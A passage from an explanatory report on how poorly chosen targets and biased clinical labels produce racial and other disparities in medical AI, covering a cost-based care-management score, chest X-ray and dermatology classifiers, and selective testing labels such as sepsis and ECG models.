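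Human review also did little for sick patients in general. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% under the random draw and 7.6% if patients had been chosen by predicted health. Doctors could have kept the original scores and still reached 6.4% by picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, and 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black.

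The doctors don't deserve all the blame for this. Enrollment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home, whether their insurance had lapsed, and other factors the auditors could not observe. Doctors may also have had good reasons to pass over some very ill patients. Still, the final enrollment looked much as it would have without a human in the loop.

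### The manufacturer's repair

After finishing their analysis, the auditors contacted the manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

The two teams then kept the sample, inputs and training process but replaced the target, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Mullainathan later cited this prototype as evidence that algorithms are easier to fix than people. The auditors took no payment from the company.

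The repair shows that a developer can remove most of this bias without new data or new statistical methods. It doesn't show that any patient got better care, because the test only compared two sets of scores on existing records. A large improvement was also likely, because the company added a prediction of health to the target and then measured the remaining bias by counting chronic conditions, which are a measure of health.

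Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the study had looked at one academic medical center, and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The national replication's data on 3.7 million people make it hard to blame one hospital for the bias in the scores. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) also found that models trained to predict high expense in a nationally representative survey inherited racial bias. Burghard's question about use is still fair, because other hospitals may have combined the score with better information. She also described the product as a rules-based system, not artificial intelligence. That distinction matters little here, because the auditors' own machine-learning models changed in the same way when the target changed.

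In a letter dated October 25, 2019, and quoted by Government Technology, the heads of New York State's health and financial services departments called on UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

### Are recorded conditions a fair measure of illness?

The audit's case against cost relies heavily on counts of chronic conditions, which also come from medical records. A condition enters the count only if a clinician diagnoses and records it. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the new target might share some of the old one's bias.

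Clinicians miss or fail to record a lot of illness. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) cites a study from England and Wales in which 30% of people whose blood tests met the criteria for moderate to severe chronic kidney disease had no code for it in their records. In five other countries, 62% to 96% of people with moderate kidney disease had no recorded diagnosis.

Gaps in medical records matter for fairness if they are larger for some groups. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the medical records of 134,513 Americans with their own reports of their health. Participants who had delayed care or struggled to afford it were missing an average of 2.0 diagnoses from their records, compared with 1.7 for everyone else. Among participants who reported having high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing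 from the records of 47% of those with poor access to care and 41% of the others. Black and Hispanic participants were more likely to have poor access.

These differences are modest. When Zink and colleagues accounted for which conditions people had, poor access lowered the chance that a reported condition appeared in the record by about 1%, or 2% if they looked only at the previous year. They also treated patients' own reports as correct, though patients can be mistaken.

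The problem can be more serious when a model predicts a single disease. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, and it underestimated the risk of diabetes for every racial group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. They point out that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health characteristics.

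If the records undercount Black patients' illnesses, the true gap at the 97th percentile would be more than one condition, which strengthens the audit's main finding. But the repair looks weaker, because its new target and the measure used to test it would share the same error.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* has this limit. It proposes comparing targets by measuring how differently a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients was 0.47 when the target was total cost, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when the target was chronic conditions. This result supports changing the target, but a measure computed from recorded conditions can't detect unrecorded ones.

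Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked their result against laboratory tests and vital signs, which do not depend on a clinician's decision to record a diagnosis. Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same scores on all five measures they used, covering blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier studies, differences of that size correspond to 7.6% and 30% higher mortality, respectively.

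This is good evidence that the gap in health was not an artifact of how doctors record diagnoses. But the evidence is also limited, because blood test results exist only for patients who were tested.

### Need is not the same as benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness might be the wrong target, because a hospital with limited places in a program presumably wants to give them to the patients it would help most. According to the audit, health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit the most.

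The two quantities are easy to write down. Let *Y*(0) be the number of emergency visits and hospital stays a patient would have without the program, and *Y*(1) the number with it. Then

risk = E[*Y*(0) | patient's data]

benefit = E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | patient's data]

A comatose patient on a ventilator is at very high risk but can gain almost nothing from a nurse's phone call. Someone who has just started insulin, or whose pharmacy has refused a prescription because of an insurance problem, may be at lower risk and have a lot to gain. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*. They ranked 9,266 people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, by risk and by benefit. All were in the top 30% for predicted risk. The top thirds of the two lists overlapped by only 20.4%, no more than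 expected from two unrelated rankings. The benefit ranking favored people with newer diagnoses and fewer other illnesses, but more trouble with insurance, medication or food.

This complicates using a count of chronic conditions as the target, because the patients with the most conditions may be those care management helps least. Choosing them could be fair with respect to need but do little good.

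Sheth and colleagues report that clinics using the benefit ranking had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months, about half the expected number. That would be a surprisingly large effect for reordering a call list, especially since only about 30% of patients took part in the program. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and four of the five researchers work for the company that provided the care and could profit from the algorithm. The estimated reduction was smaller for Black patients (64.7) than for White patients (106.1), but the margins of error were so wide that the study found no difference by race.

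Randomized trials give less reason to expect large benefits from care management. In *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients*, Duru, Harwood and colleagues (2025) studied 93,379 people whom an insurer had selected for high past and predicted spending. Nurses offered telephone coordination to a random 60% of those the insurer enrolled in the trial. Over a year, the offer made no difference to emergency visits, hospital admissions or costs. Only 26% of the treatment group took part, but the researchers found no effect among willing participants either. More intensive programs may do better. Another randomized evaluation, *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (2022), found that one such program reduced total medical expense.

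If a program does little for anyone, patients lose less by being left out of it than we might infer from the audit's numbers. But the insurer in the trial by Duru and colleagues chose its patients by spending, so we can't tell from the result how the sick, low-spending patients whom a cost model overlooks would have fared. A model that predicts benefit may still overlook them. Sheth and colleagues defined benefit as a reduction in hospital use, and a patient who cannot easily get to a hospital has few visits to prevent, however ill they are.

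## Labels written by clinicians for X-rays and skin photographs

The care-management algorithm's labels were accurate, but its target was poorly chosen. In models that interpret medical images, the labels are more often the problem than the target. Detecting pneumonia or skin cancer is a worthwhile goal, but the label on each image usually records a clinician's opinion, and clinicians may miss more disease in some groups of patients than in others.

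### How an image gets its label

Researchers who need labels for hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays take them from radiologists' reports. A program searches each report for a list of diseases and records each as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Developers then reduce these four answers to two. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) counted every answer except "positive" as negative, and labeled any X-ray with no disease marked positive as "no finding".

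Labels turn clinicians' omissions and doubts into firm answers. If a radiologist overlooks a small nodule, the model is trained as if the lung were clear. A report that calls pneumonia possible can produce the same label as one that rules it out. Labels also hide disagreement between clinicians. *From Algorithm to Bedside* points out that a "pneumonia" label depends on which radiologist labelled the image and how, but the model is trained on a single answer.

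The program also misreads reports. Researchers often measure its accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 only if the program finds every true case and adds no false ones. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) cites F1 scores for "no finding" of 0.77 on the large CheXpert collection and 0.54 on another, MIMIC-CXR. If the program missed true cases as often as it added false ones, a score of 0.54 would mean that 46% of its "no finding" labels were wrong. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper from Seyyed-Kalantari's group, calls such labels "silver" at best.

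Dermatologists often label skin photographs by eye, without examining the patient or knowing the patient's medical history. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, is a much better reference standard for cancer. But doctors don't routinely biopsy lesions that look harmless, so biopsy results exist for only some photographs.

### False "no finding" results on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on each of three public chest X-ray collections and on all three combined. The models received only the images, not the patients' age, sex or race. Their average AUROC across diseases was between 0.81 and 0.86, at or near the best published performance.

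The researchers then measured how often each model called a patient healthy when the label recorded a disease:

false "no finding" rate = P(model predicts "no finding" | label records a disease, group)

This is the false negative rate for disease of any kind. It matters most if a hospital uses the model to decide who sees a doctor first, because patients the model classifies as healthy go to the back of the queue. The researchers applied the same threshold to all patients.

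| Collection | Source | X-rays | Sex with the highest rate | Age group with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | Women | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | Women | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 112,120 | Men | Over 80 |
| Combined | All three | 707,626 | Women | Under 20 |

At the time, only MIMIC-CXR came with data on race and insurance. There, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid had higher rates of false "no finding" results than other groups, and Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the NIH collection is the exception in the table partly because it contained few patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

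Groups with more false "no finding" results generally had fewer false alarms. If the models had simply been less reliable for these groups, both kinds of error should have been more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed underserved patients, and might be amplifying the bias of the doctors whose reports supplied the labels.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

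Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) reply in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not distinguish a biased model from biased data. One difficulty is that healthy X-rays are more common in some groups. In CheXpert, the share of women with "no finding" ranged by race from 7% to 9% among those over 40 and from 14% to 21% among those under 40.

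Such differences change both error rates when a model uses a single threshold. In the invented example below, a model sorts X-rays into those that look clear and those that look abnormal. Healthy patients account for 80% of the clear-looking X-rays and 5% of the abnormal-looking ones. These percentages are the same for older and younger patients, and every label is correct.

| Invented example, per 1,000 X-rays | Older patients | Younger patients |
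|---|---|---|
| X-rays that look clear to the model | 100 | 300 |
| Ill patients | 875 | 725 |
| Ill patients whom the model calls healthy | 20 (2.3%) | 60 (8.3%) |
| Healthy patients | 125 | 275 |
| Healthy patients whom the model calls ill | 45 (36%) | 35 (13%) |

A given result from this model indicates the same probability of illness at any age. Yet the model misclassifies ill patients as healthy more than three times as often when they are younger, and misclassifies healthy patients as ill less often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this combination as a sign of selective underdiagnosis.

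Label errors can also create a gap between groups in the rate of false "no finding" results. Suppose the labelling program wrongly finds a disease in the reports of 10% of healthy patients, whatever their age. A perfect model would correctly return "no finding" for these patients, but the test would count each result as an error. In a group of 1,000 that includes 100 healthy patients, there would be 10 such errors among the 910 patients labelled as ill, or 1.1%. With 250 healthy patients, there would be 25 among 775, or 3.2%.

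Diseases that doctors missed affect the test differently. A fair model would recognise some of these patients as ill, and the test would count these correct diagnoses as false alarms. A model that had learned to miss the same patients would agree with the labels, so the test might show no gap. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore find the study's reasoning contradictory. The measured gap shows underdiagnosis by the model only if the test labels are largely correct. But the study's researchers split each collection at random into training and test sets, so the training labels would then be largely correct too, and the model could not have learned its bias from them.

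Underserved groups had fewer apparent false alarms, so the gap can't be explained just by a fair model correcting doctors' missed diagnoses. It could still come from differences in how common disease is, from the labelling program's errors, or from a model that learned to underdiagnose.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a single reply to both this critique and *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), in the same journal. They had already conceded in their original paper that the labels might contain the same bias as the models. They had also argued there that the cause of a gap does not excuse it: if a model wrongly sends more Black patients to the back of the queue because disease is rarer among them, those patients are still worse off.

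Bernhardt and colleagues answer that the remedy depends on the cause. Developers can correct for differences in age or disease rates by rebalancing the data or adjusting thresholds. If the labels are systematically wrong, relabeling the images is the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues dislike separate thresholds for each group, partly because the number of thresholds grows quickly when developers consider combinations of race, sex and age.

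The study shows that, at one threshold, these models would miss recorded disease more often in some groups. That is a good reason not to use them for triage without further checks, but it is much weaker evidence that the models learned underdiagnosis from doctors.

### How to tell a biased model from biased test labels

A second set of labels would help, as with the breast scans described earlier. Radiologists who don't know a patient's race or sex could reread a random sample of X-rays from each group, including those labeled "no finding". Results from CT scans or later diagnoses would be even better, because the second radiologists might miss the same faint signs as the first.

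If the gap disappears when the model is tested against the better labels, the old test labels caused it. If it remains among patients with similar ages and diseases, the model is the source. Retraining the model on corrected labels would then show whether the training labels caused the gap.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, written in part by some of the original researchers, describes part of such a check. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had marked "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity, to check whether they described a healthy chest. The radiologist saw only the text, so this method can catch the program's mistakes but not a disease missed by the radiologist who wrote the report.

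The gap persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that learns from images and text together. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's false "no finding" rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Age groups have very different rates of disease, so this result is open to the same objection from Bernhardt and colleagues.

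### Models can identify race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The models reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and also performed well on data from other hospitals.

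The researchers could not find where the information came from. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave only 0.65. The models still worked after the researchers removed information about bone density, and in most cases one-ninth of the image was enough.

Evidence is mixed on whether models can predict race from other kinds of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from heart ultrasound videos. Its experiments suggest that the models' predictions of race relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn to predict race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

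Gichoya and colleagues' result suggests that withholding race from an X-ray model won't protect it from biased labels for one group. But they trained their models specifically to identify race, so the result doesn't show that a model trained to find pneumonia uses the same information, or that using it would make the model less fair. The diabetes model, for example, became better calibrated when it used race. Gichoya and colleagues write that the ability to predict race is "itself not the issue of importance", but they still consider it an enormous risk because clinicians often can't see race in the same images and so may not notice when a model relies on it.

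### Models and dermatologists on biopsied skin lesions

Dermatology allows a more direct test of clinicians' labels because a biopsy can show whether they were right. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied. The Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) set includes 208 images of light skin, 207 of dark skin and 241 of skin tones in between.

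Daneshjou and colleagues classified patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale. Weir, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) explain in *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* that the scale describes how skin burns and tans, and that it correlates poorly with measured skin color. Where possible, Daneshjou and colleagues paired each lesion on dark skin with one of the same diagnosis on light skin, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. Biopsies had found cancer in the lesions shown in 49 of the light-skin images and 48 of the dark-skin images.

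Three models and three dermatologists classified each lesion as malignant or not. The table shows the AUROC of each model and of a score formed by adding the dermatologists' votes.

| | Original tests | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
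| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | – | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All three models did much worse on light skin than in their original tests, and worse still on dark skin. At the threshold that had worked best on each model's original data, ModelDerm missed 59% of cancers on light skin and 88% on dark skin, while DeepDerm missed 31% and 77%. The HAM 10000 model classified almost every lesion as benign, so its threshold didn't work for any skin tone.

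By majority vote, the dermatologists missed 16% of cancers on light skin and 60% on dark skin. They called 40% of benign lesions malignant on light skin and 21% on dark skin. Biopsies found cancer in 24% of the light-skin lesions and 23% of the dark-skin lesions. The label-error formula implies that if developers had used the dermatologists' votes as labels, about 50% of the light-skin lesions and 25% of the dark-skin lesions would have been labeled malignant.

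Rare diseases explain much of the gap. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types, compared with only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. Among common diseases alone, the dermatologists' AUROC was about the same for both groups, but they still missed 38% of common cancers on dark skin and 7% on light skin. This suggests that they could tell which lesions looked worse in both groups but were more reluctant to call them cancer on dark skin, although 16 cases are too few to be sure.

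Most other tests of clinicians also found lower diagnostic accuracy on darker skin. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. In *Comparison of visual diagnostic accuracy of dermatologists practicing in Germany*, a survey of 129 dermatologists, participants correctly identified 72.1% of skin diseases in photographs of light skin and 52.8% in photographs of darker skin.

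Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. None of the studies took place where most patients have darker skin, so they can't show whether the problem is doctors' lack of practice or the difficulty of the task. Some conditions are easier to recognise on dark skin, such as tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's pigment.

### Wrong labels or too few images of dark skin?

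The HAM 10000 model shows that better labels alone would not make accuracy equal across skin tones. Biopsies had confirmed every cancer in its training data, but its AUROC was still 0.15 lower on dark skin than on light skin. When only common diseases were included, the gap was 0.13. The training images came mostly from White patients, so a shortage of images of dark skin is a more likely cause than wrong cancer labels.

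Daneshjou and colleagues then trained DeepDerm and the HAM 10000 model further on part of the DDI set and tested them on the rest. This closed the gap, with DeepDerm reaching 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM 10000 model reaching 0.74 and 0.77. Both did better on dark skin than the dermatologists had. But the new images added dark skin, rare diseases and biopsy-confirmed labels together, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. Three training methods meant to even out performance did not close the gap when they used only DeepDerm's existing data.

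Separating the effect of visual labels from the effect of the number of dark-skin images would require training models on the same photographs with two sets of labels, one from dermatologists' visual judgments and one from biopsies, and then varying the number of dark-skin images separately. Daneshjou and colleagues cite a partial test by Hekler and colleagues, in which a melanoma model trained on dermatologists' consensus did significantly worse than one trained on biopsy results. This shows that visual labels can worsen a model's performance, but not that the effect is larger on dark skin.

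Training on equal numbers of images may not be enough to make AI perform equally well on lighter and darker skin. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, a small 2021 study, used equal numbers for both, and the model for darker skin still did worse.

Unfamiliar diseases may reduce a model's accuracy more than differences in skin tone do. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on skin cancer images and three more general models. The cancer model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across categories) fell from 0.62 on familiar cancer images to 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of other skin conditions. On DDI, the gap between the best- and worst-served skin types was 0.10 to 0.18 for the four models, and the worst-served group was not always the darkest. Each skin type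 had only 55 to 77 test images, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst groups. The two collections also used different diagnostic categories, so the two effects aren't strictly comparable.

### A bias that label-checking software misses

*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can learn annotators' habits from a different kind of label. The study examined SkinCon, a dataset in which annotators marked visible signs such as redness or scaling in photographs. Models trained on SkinCon can list the signs behind a diagnosis so that a doctor can check the reasoning.

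Redness is harder to see on dark skin. When Li and colleagues compared photographs of the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If annotators marked redness in half of the light-skin photographs of a disease, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin ones. Scaling and raised bumps, which don't depend on color, showed no clear difference.

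Li and colleagues then trained a model on these labels without using skin type as an input. On new photographs, the model's odds ratio for redness was 0.25, close to the annotators' 0.17.

They also tested three methods that developers use to find wrong labels. They used captions that dermatologists had checked as a reference, and looked for photographs where the caption mentioned redness but SkinCon did not. A simple rule based only on how common redness was in each disease found these cases with an AUROC of 0.72, while the three methods scored between 0.48 and 0.65. All three rely on a model trained on the suspect labels, so they may fail to flag an omission that the model has learned. One method was three to four times as likely to flag a "redness present" label on dark skin as on light skin, and only about half as likely to flag a "redness absent" label, so a developer who corrected labels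 based on its flags could make the bias worse.

Some of the difference in redness could be real, since patients with the same disease may be at different stages. Li and colleagues tried to check this by testing whether captions for photographs that SkinCon had marked as having no redness mentioned it more often on dark skin. The result was inconclusive because only 109 photographs were usable. The dermatologists who checked the captions had worked from the same photographs and may have missed the same signs.

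### Recent performance on darker skin

A December 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, estimates that AUROC is 0.07 lower on darker skin. This gap is smaller than those Daneshjou and colleagues measured before further training, but large enough to delay some cancer diagnoses. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested a general-purpose model from 2024 on 324 biopsy-confirmed images and found that it was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on darker skin.

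Skin type is an imperfect measure in these comparisons. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* found that the Monk scale, which classifies skin by its visible shade, captured differences in a melanoma model's scores better than the Fitzpatrick scale did. Studies that sort patients by Fitzpatrick type may therefore miss part of the effect of skin tone.

Giving doctors a model's advice doesn't necessarily close the gap either. In one study that Ding and colleagues reviewed, AI support made general practitioners more accurate on both light and dark skin, but it helped more on light skin, so the gap widened.

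## Labels that depend on whom clinicians test and treat

The DDI set includes only skin lesions that doctors had biopsied, so Daneshjou and colleagues' results may not hold for lesions that doctors examined but did not biopsy. Most expensive or invasive tests have this problem because their results are selective labels, available only for patients whom a clinician chose to test. Treatment causes a related problem because it can change or hide the outcome a model is supposed to predict.

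### Verification bias, the older name

Medical statisticians call the problem verification bias, because doctors verify the diagnosis with the reference standard in only some patients. Suppose 140 of 1,000 patients are ill. A screening test is positive for 100 of them and for 100 of the 860 who are well, so it catches 71% of the ill. Doctors then use the reference standard on all 200 patients who screened positive, but on only a random 80 of the 800 who screened negative. Those 80 include 4 of the 40 ill patients whom the screening test missed. A researcher who looks only at verified patients will count 104 ill people, 100 of whom screened positive, and conclude that the screening test catches 96% of the ill.

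*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It takes the rate of disease among verified patients with each test result and applies it to all patients with that result. In the example, 4 of the 80 verified negatives were ill, or 5%, which implies 40 missed cases among all 800 negatives and brings the estimate back to 71%. The correction works if doctors choose whom to verify based on the screening result alone. If they also favor negatives who look unwell, more than 5% of the verified negatives will be ill, and the correction will overstate how many cases the test misses.

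Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017 under the name "selective labels". It also arises outside medicine, and Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, mention lending and hiring. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as having data "collected under the very decision system we seek to improve".

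### Dropping untested patients or counting them as healthy

Some developers train only on patients who have a test result. Their labels are as accurate as the test, but the training data leave out the kind of patient whom doctors don't test, even though a hospital may want to use the model to decide whom to test. Other developers keep the untested patients and record them as healthy. This includes everyone in the training data, but mislabels every ill patient whom doctors failed to test.

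The definition of a disease can force untested patients to be labeled negative. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that several definitions of sepsis depend on laboratory tests such as blood cultures, so an untested patient is negative by definition.

Suppose the test is always right, and patients with the same recorded features are equally likely to be ill whether or not doctors test them. Counting the untested as healthy then gives, for each kind of patient,

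P(positive label) = P(ill) × P(tested)

This is the label-error formula with the detection rate equal to the testing rate and no false alarms. If two groups are equally ill, the one that doctors test less often will therefore look healthier.

Testing rates differ between groups. Chang compared 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Black patients were less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. Undertesting means testing one group less often than another at the same level of risk. The difference in MIMIC-IV doesn't prove that doctors undertested Black patients, because the two groups may have come to the hospital with different problems.

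Unequal testing doesn't always produce a worse model for the group with fewer tests. In one of Chang's simulations, patients with the same features had the same risk, but one group contained more high-risk patients. The AUROC gap between the groups grew as the simulated doctors missed more of the ill patients in the high-risk group. When they instead missed nearly all the ill patients in the low-risk group, the gap was at most 0.01, because most ill patients belonged to the high-risk group and still had correct labels. But a small AUROC gap doesn't guarantee that the predicted risks are right.

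Chang and Wiens propose a correction that treats an untested patient's illness as unknown and estimates it:

1. Train a model to predict illness, using tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate the chance that doctors would test each patient, based on the patient's features and group.
3. Label every tested patient with the real result, and every untested patient with the first model's estimated probability of illness.
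4. Retrain the first model on these labels, with a penalty if its predicted risk multiplied by the chance of testing disagrees with the recorded label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The penalty lowers the predicted risk of untested patients, most strongly where testing is common. This offsets the tendency of ordinary training to overestimate risk in well-tested groups relative to others. The method assumes that group membership affects who gets tested but doesn't affect who is ill once the model accounts for the other features. That assumption would be wrong for a disease that causes different symptoms in men and women, unless the recorded features captured the difference.

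In one set of simulations by Chang and Wiens, doctors tested a quarter of all patients and were twice as likely to test the group in which the disease was half as common. The relationship between patients' features and the disease varied across simulations. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the correction and 0.815 for dropping them. But dropping them was less reliable, as its AUROC fell to 0.623 in the worst case, while the correction's never fell below 0.768.

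The researchers also tried the correction on the hospital records of 5,301 patients. Doctors had ordered blood cultures for about 90% of them, so the researchers treated the sepsis labels as correct and hid some of the labels according to invented testing rules. The correction reached a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the original labels. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients than the correction did, although one of those three ranked patients worse than chance. Real doctors may follow more complicated rules than the invented ones, so the correction could do worse in practice.

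### How selective testing can reverse a model's ranking

Dropping untested patients can do more damage than these simulations suggest. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied diagnoses that include cases the model's inputs cannot reveal. For example, some heart attacks leave clear signs on an ECG, but other dangerous reductions in the heart's blood supply can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors find those cases from symptoms and blood tests, which an ECG model doesn't have.

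Consider patients who all have the same normal-looking ECG. Let *π* be the share with disease that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors test a share *a* of the patients with this invisible disease and a share *b* of the others. By Bayes' rule,

odds of invisible disease if tested = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *a*/*b*

odds of invisible disease if untested = *π*/(1 − *π*) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

Suppose 10% of these patients have invisible disease, so the odds of disease are 1/9. Doctors test 90% of the patients with the disease because of their symptoms, but only 10% of those without it. Among tested patients, the odds become 1/9 × 9 = 1, a prevalence of 50%. Among untested patients, they become 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, a prevalence of about 1.2%.

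A model trained on tested patients will therefore learn that half of the people with this normal-looking ECG are ill. Other patients have an abnormal ECG. Disease that the ECG doesn't show is just as common among them, and another 30% have disease that it does show. Doctors test 90% of these patients regardless of symptoms, so both kinds of disease are as common among those tested as in the whole group.

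| Invented example | Normal-looking ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With disease the ECG doesn't show | 100 | 100 |
| With disease the ECG shows | 0 | 300 |
| Tested | 180 | 900 |
| Ill among the tested | 90 (50%) | 360 (40%) |
| Ill among the untested | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The model assigns a higher risk to the normal-looking ECG than to the other one, which is correct for tested patients but badly wrong for untested ones. Schubert and colleagues found that this reversal occurs only with both selective testing and invisible disease. In a simulation with strongly selective testing, AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once invisible cases made up 35% to 40% of all cases. They calculated the risks among tested patients exactly, so poor training did not cause the reversal.

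Schubert and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real patients. Doctors check for blocked heart arteries with cardiac catheterization, threading a thin tube into the arteries. Using emergency department records from an urban academic hospital, the researchers trained three ECG models on catheterized patients to predict whether a patient would get a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. They also applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which doctors had ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody knew the state of these patients' arteries, so the researchers checked whether the models predicted major cardiac events over the next 30 days.

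For comparison, they trained more models on patients from Chongqing, China, who had all undergone an invasive examination of their arteries. Each of these models learned to detect a different diagnosis.

| What the model learned to predict | AUROC for stent or bypass, catheterized patients | AUROC for later cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
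| Heart attack from a fully or nearly blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina | 0.687 | 0.517 |

The three models with the best results in catheterized patients did worse than guessing in untested patients. The models trained on heart attacks did much better in the untested group. Unstable angina is a reduction in the heart's blood supply that has not caused measurable muscle damage, and it often does not show on an ECG. Untested patients with the lowest scores for unstable angina had the most cardiac events, which followed 34.3% of visits in the lowest tenth of scores and 5.7% in the highest tenth.

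Later events are an imperfect measure of missed disease. Many missed cases don't lead to an event within 30 days, and patients can have events for other reasons. Doctors may also avoid catheterizing very frail patients, who are more likely to die whatever the state of their arteries. The researchers found a similar pattern when they counted only deaths, or only events with a blood marker of heart damage, but neither check rules out an effect of frailty.

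The result for unstable angina may also have a simpler cause. In the Chongqing training data, 23% of the ECGs from patients without unstable angina came from patients with a heart attack. A model could therefore learn to predict unstable angina partly from the absence of heart-attack signs, and would then give low scores to patients in danger. This fits the model's AUROC for later events, which was only 0.402 even among catheterized patients. The evidence from the stent and bypass models is stronger, because they worked well on tested patients and failed on untested patients at the same hospital.

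### When a predicted death comes true

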